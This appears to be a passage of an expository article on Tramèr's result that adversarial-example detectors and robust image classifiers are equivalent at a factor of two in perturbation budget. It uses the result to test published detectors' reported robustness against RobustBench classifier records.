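A one-dimensional example shows why the budget halves. Suppose the clean image, a cat, is at 0 and ε is 8. The system labels everything from −3 to 3 as a cat, rejects everything else up to a distance of 8, and labels an image at 9 as a dog. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, and the only labelled images it can find are cats. If the attacker moves the cat to 6, the classifier searches from 2 to 10 and may find the dog.

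### The link to error-correcting codes

Tramèr's proof resembles a standard argument about sending messages over a noisy channel. Suppose a sender sends each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who gets 010 knows there was an error. Turning one valid message into the other takes three errors, so the receiver can detect one or two.

The receiver corrects errors by picking the nearest valid message. This works for a single error, since 010 is closer to 000 than to 111. After two errors, 000 might arrive as 011, and the receiver would wrongly pick 111. In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. In the theorem, a clean image corresponds to the valid message, an attacked image to the noisy one, and the size of the perturbation to the number of errors.

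### A robust classifier gives a robust detector

The converse of the theorem also holds, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector. The detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

If the classifier is right everywhere within ε/2 of a clean image x, the detector accepts x, since every image that close has the same label. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε to x̂, and the detector accepts x̂. Then every image within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so its label is correct and is the same as the label of x̂. The label of x̂ is therefore correct.

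Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof assumes that there is always a point halfway between two images. This is true for the l2 and l-infinity norms but not for some other measures.

The classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on clean images as the original system. In the other direction, clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector built from a classifier accepts a clean image and labels it correctly only if the classifier was robust on that image.

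Together, the two results make robust detection and robust classification equivalent, apart from the factor of two and the computing time. Known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors at twice the perturbation budget. (Tramèr's text has half the budget, but twice follows from the theorem.) The equivalence doesn't cover attacks that replace one connected patch of the image. The proof adds two distances, and this step fails for such attacks because two small patches in opposite corners don't form one patch of twice the size.

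### What published detectors imply

Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but it can be estimated from a detector's error rates at one threshold. The system fails on an image if it mislabels the clean version, flags the clean version or misses an attack on it. Even if these failures all fall on different images,

error ≤ FPR + missed share of attacks + clean error

Tramèr applied this to the detector from *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's clean error was 5%. Against l2 attacks with a budget of 4, the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial images at an FPR of at most 20%. The total error is therefore at most 5% + 19% + 20% = 44%, so the robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%, and could be as high as 80% if the failures overlap.

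By the theorem, this implies that a slow classifier exists with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an l2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. Tramèr concluded that the attack used in the test, although it was made with knowledge of the detector, was probably too weak to find the worst case.

The same detector's MNIST result is even less plausible. The l2 budget was 8.9, more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace one real digit with another within that budget, and no detector could flag the replacement without also flagging clean images.

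Tramèr repeated the calculation for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known at the time. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | l2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| KD | CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
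| MD | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet | l-infinity, 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | l-infinity, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. The margin is at least 11 percentage points for nine of the 12 detectors, but only 2 to 7 for the other three. None of the 14 papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

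Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr read their results as approximations of the worst case. That reading doesn't fit a paper that claims only to detect the attacks it tested. The survey therefore shows that the results are implausible as worst-case guarantees, but it doesn't show that the measurements were wrong.

### Why an AUROC alone is not enough

Tramèr left out detectors that reported only an AUROC, because the calculation needs the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed at the same threshold. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 could score 5% of adversarial images below every clean image and the rest above them all. Some threshold would then give no false positives and miss 5% of attacks. If the classifier's clean error is also 5%, the implied robust accuracy is at least 90%.

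The same AUROC could come from a detector that mixes 32% of the adversarial images evenly with the highest-scoring 32% of clean images and scores the other adversarial images above them all. The two error rates then add up to at least 32% at any threshold, so the calculation guarantees only 63%.

The range is narrow only when the AUROC is almost exactly 1. EPS-AD's AUROC of 1.0000 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 means that, at some threshold, the FPR and the share of adversarial images missed add up to at most about 1%. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is about 95% accurate, so if this result held in the worst case, it would imply a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of about 94% at 2/255. Zhang and colleagues don't claim this, since the attackers in their tests did not know about EPS-AD.

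### The comparison with current classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers hardened against attacks, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now 73.71% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. A detector with a higher robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply a new record. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024.

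Several of the implied classifiers would still set records. A classifier that kept 81% accuracy at 10/255, as MD's result implies, would keep at least 81% at 8/255 and lead the CIFAR-10 list by more than 7 points. NIC's 96% at 2/255 is higher than the best accuracy of any hardened classifier on that list even on clean images, which is 95.23%. This second comparison is looser because most of the listed classifiers were built for perturbations of up to 8/255, and training for smaller ones usually lowers clean accuracy less.

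RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for l2 attacks uses a budget of 0.5. The highest score is 87.28%, according to Bunzel, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, 2023) reports 84.86%. According to Tramèr's survey, a 2020 detector by Yin and colleagues implies a score of at least 90% at a budget of 0.85. That would also mean at least 90% at 0.5, which would be a new record. RobustBench has no list for an l2 budget of 2, so the comparison of 56% with 10% can't be updated directly.

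One of the gaps has probably closed. NIC's ImageNet result implies a robust accuracy of 68% at 1/255. The top ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison is 78.80% accurate on clean images and 62.12% accurate under attack at 4/255, so its accuracy under attack at the much smaller budget of 1/255 may well exceed 68%.

The classifiers' scores are also upper limits, because stronger attacks than those already tried could lower them. A stronger test lowered the second-ranked CIFAR-10 entry from 75.28% to 73.10%, and another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. If the remaining scores are also too high, the gap between the detectors' implied results and the classifiers' true results is even larger.

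### Does it matter that the implied classifier is slow?

The classifier in Tramèr's proof must search a huge number of images whenever the detector rejects one, and nobody knows how to do this reliably for a deep network. One might therefore object that the detectors work and that robust classification is easier with unlimited computing time.

Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is doing as well on new ones. For one artificial task, theorists have proved that more robust classifiers need more data, no matter how much computing power is available. The classifier in Tramèr's proof gets no extra data, because it uses an already trained detector and does all its extra computation when it classifies an image. Tramèr acknowledges that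 this evidence is not a proof.

Later progress somewhat weakens this reply. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with an extra million synthetic images has a robust accuracy of 64.20%, while one trained with 50 million has 70.69%. Wang reports that the second result used no external datasets, so researchers can to some extent replace new photographs with computing power. But the 6.5-point gain is smaller than most of the gaps in the survey, and it came from more computation during training, not from a search at test time.

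Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector had almost the same robust accuracy at twice the perturbation size, with 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr considers this weaker support than it looks, because unlimited computing time would clearly help with certification by making it possible to check every image within the perturbation limit.

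*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) considers attackers and defenders with limited resources. In its framework, detecting attacks and correcting their effects are equivalent for classification, but not for tasks that generate content.

### Results against attackers who know the detector

Some detector papers include tests against an attacker who knows the detector. Deng and colleagues report that LiBRe's AUROC on ImageNet fell below 0.26 on seven of ten attacks when the attacker also took the detector into account. Yun and colleagues report that, in RLT's hardest test, the system kept a robust accuracy of about 21% to 23% at an FPR of 5% with an ordinary classifier, and about 93% with an adversarially trained one.

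Reversing LiBRe's scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector would then miss the images from unaware attackers that it now detects well.

The RLT figures aren't directly comparable with Tramèr's measure, because Yun and colleagues count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and don't subtract clean images that the detector flags. If the adversarially trained classifier were 85% accurate on clean images, the 93% would correspond to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74% at 8/255. That would imply that a slow classifier exists with a robust accuracy of at least 74% at 4/255. The best real classifier in Tramèr's comparison already reached 79% at 4/255, so this result, unlike most in the survey, would be plausible as a worst case.

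### Attackers who don't know about the detector

Deng and colleagues accept that attackers with full knowledge of LiBRe would probably defeat it, but argue that it is powerful against attackers without that knowledge. This is a reasonable defence, and Tramèr's theorem doesn't contradict it, since the theorem is about the worst case.

Adding a detector can also hurt performance on clean images less than hardening the classifier does. Bunzel found that hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. A detector with an FPR of 1% rejects 1% of clean images and leaves the classifier's other answers unchanged, unless it replaces the classifier, as LiBRe does.

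The detector's usefulness then depends on what share of attacks come from people who know about it. Suppose it catches 95% of images from unaware attackers and 20% from aware ones. If one attack in ten comes from an aware attacker, it catches 87.5% of all attacks, and if half do, it catches 57.5%. AUROC tables don't measure this share, which can change over time. Attackers have more reason to learn about the detector when they have more to gain from an attack. If the detector is RLT, whose code is public, an owner who relies on secrecy would have to hide that the system uses it, or at least hide the trained networks and the threshold.
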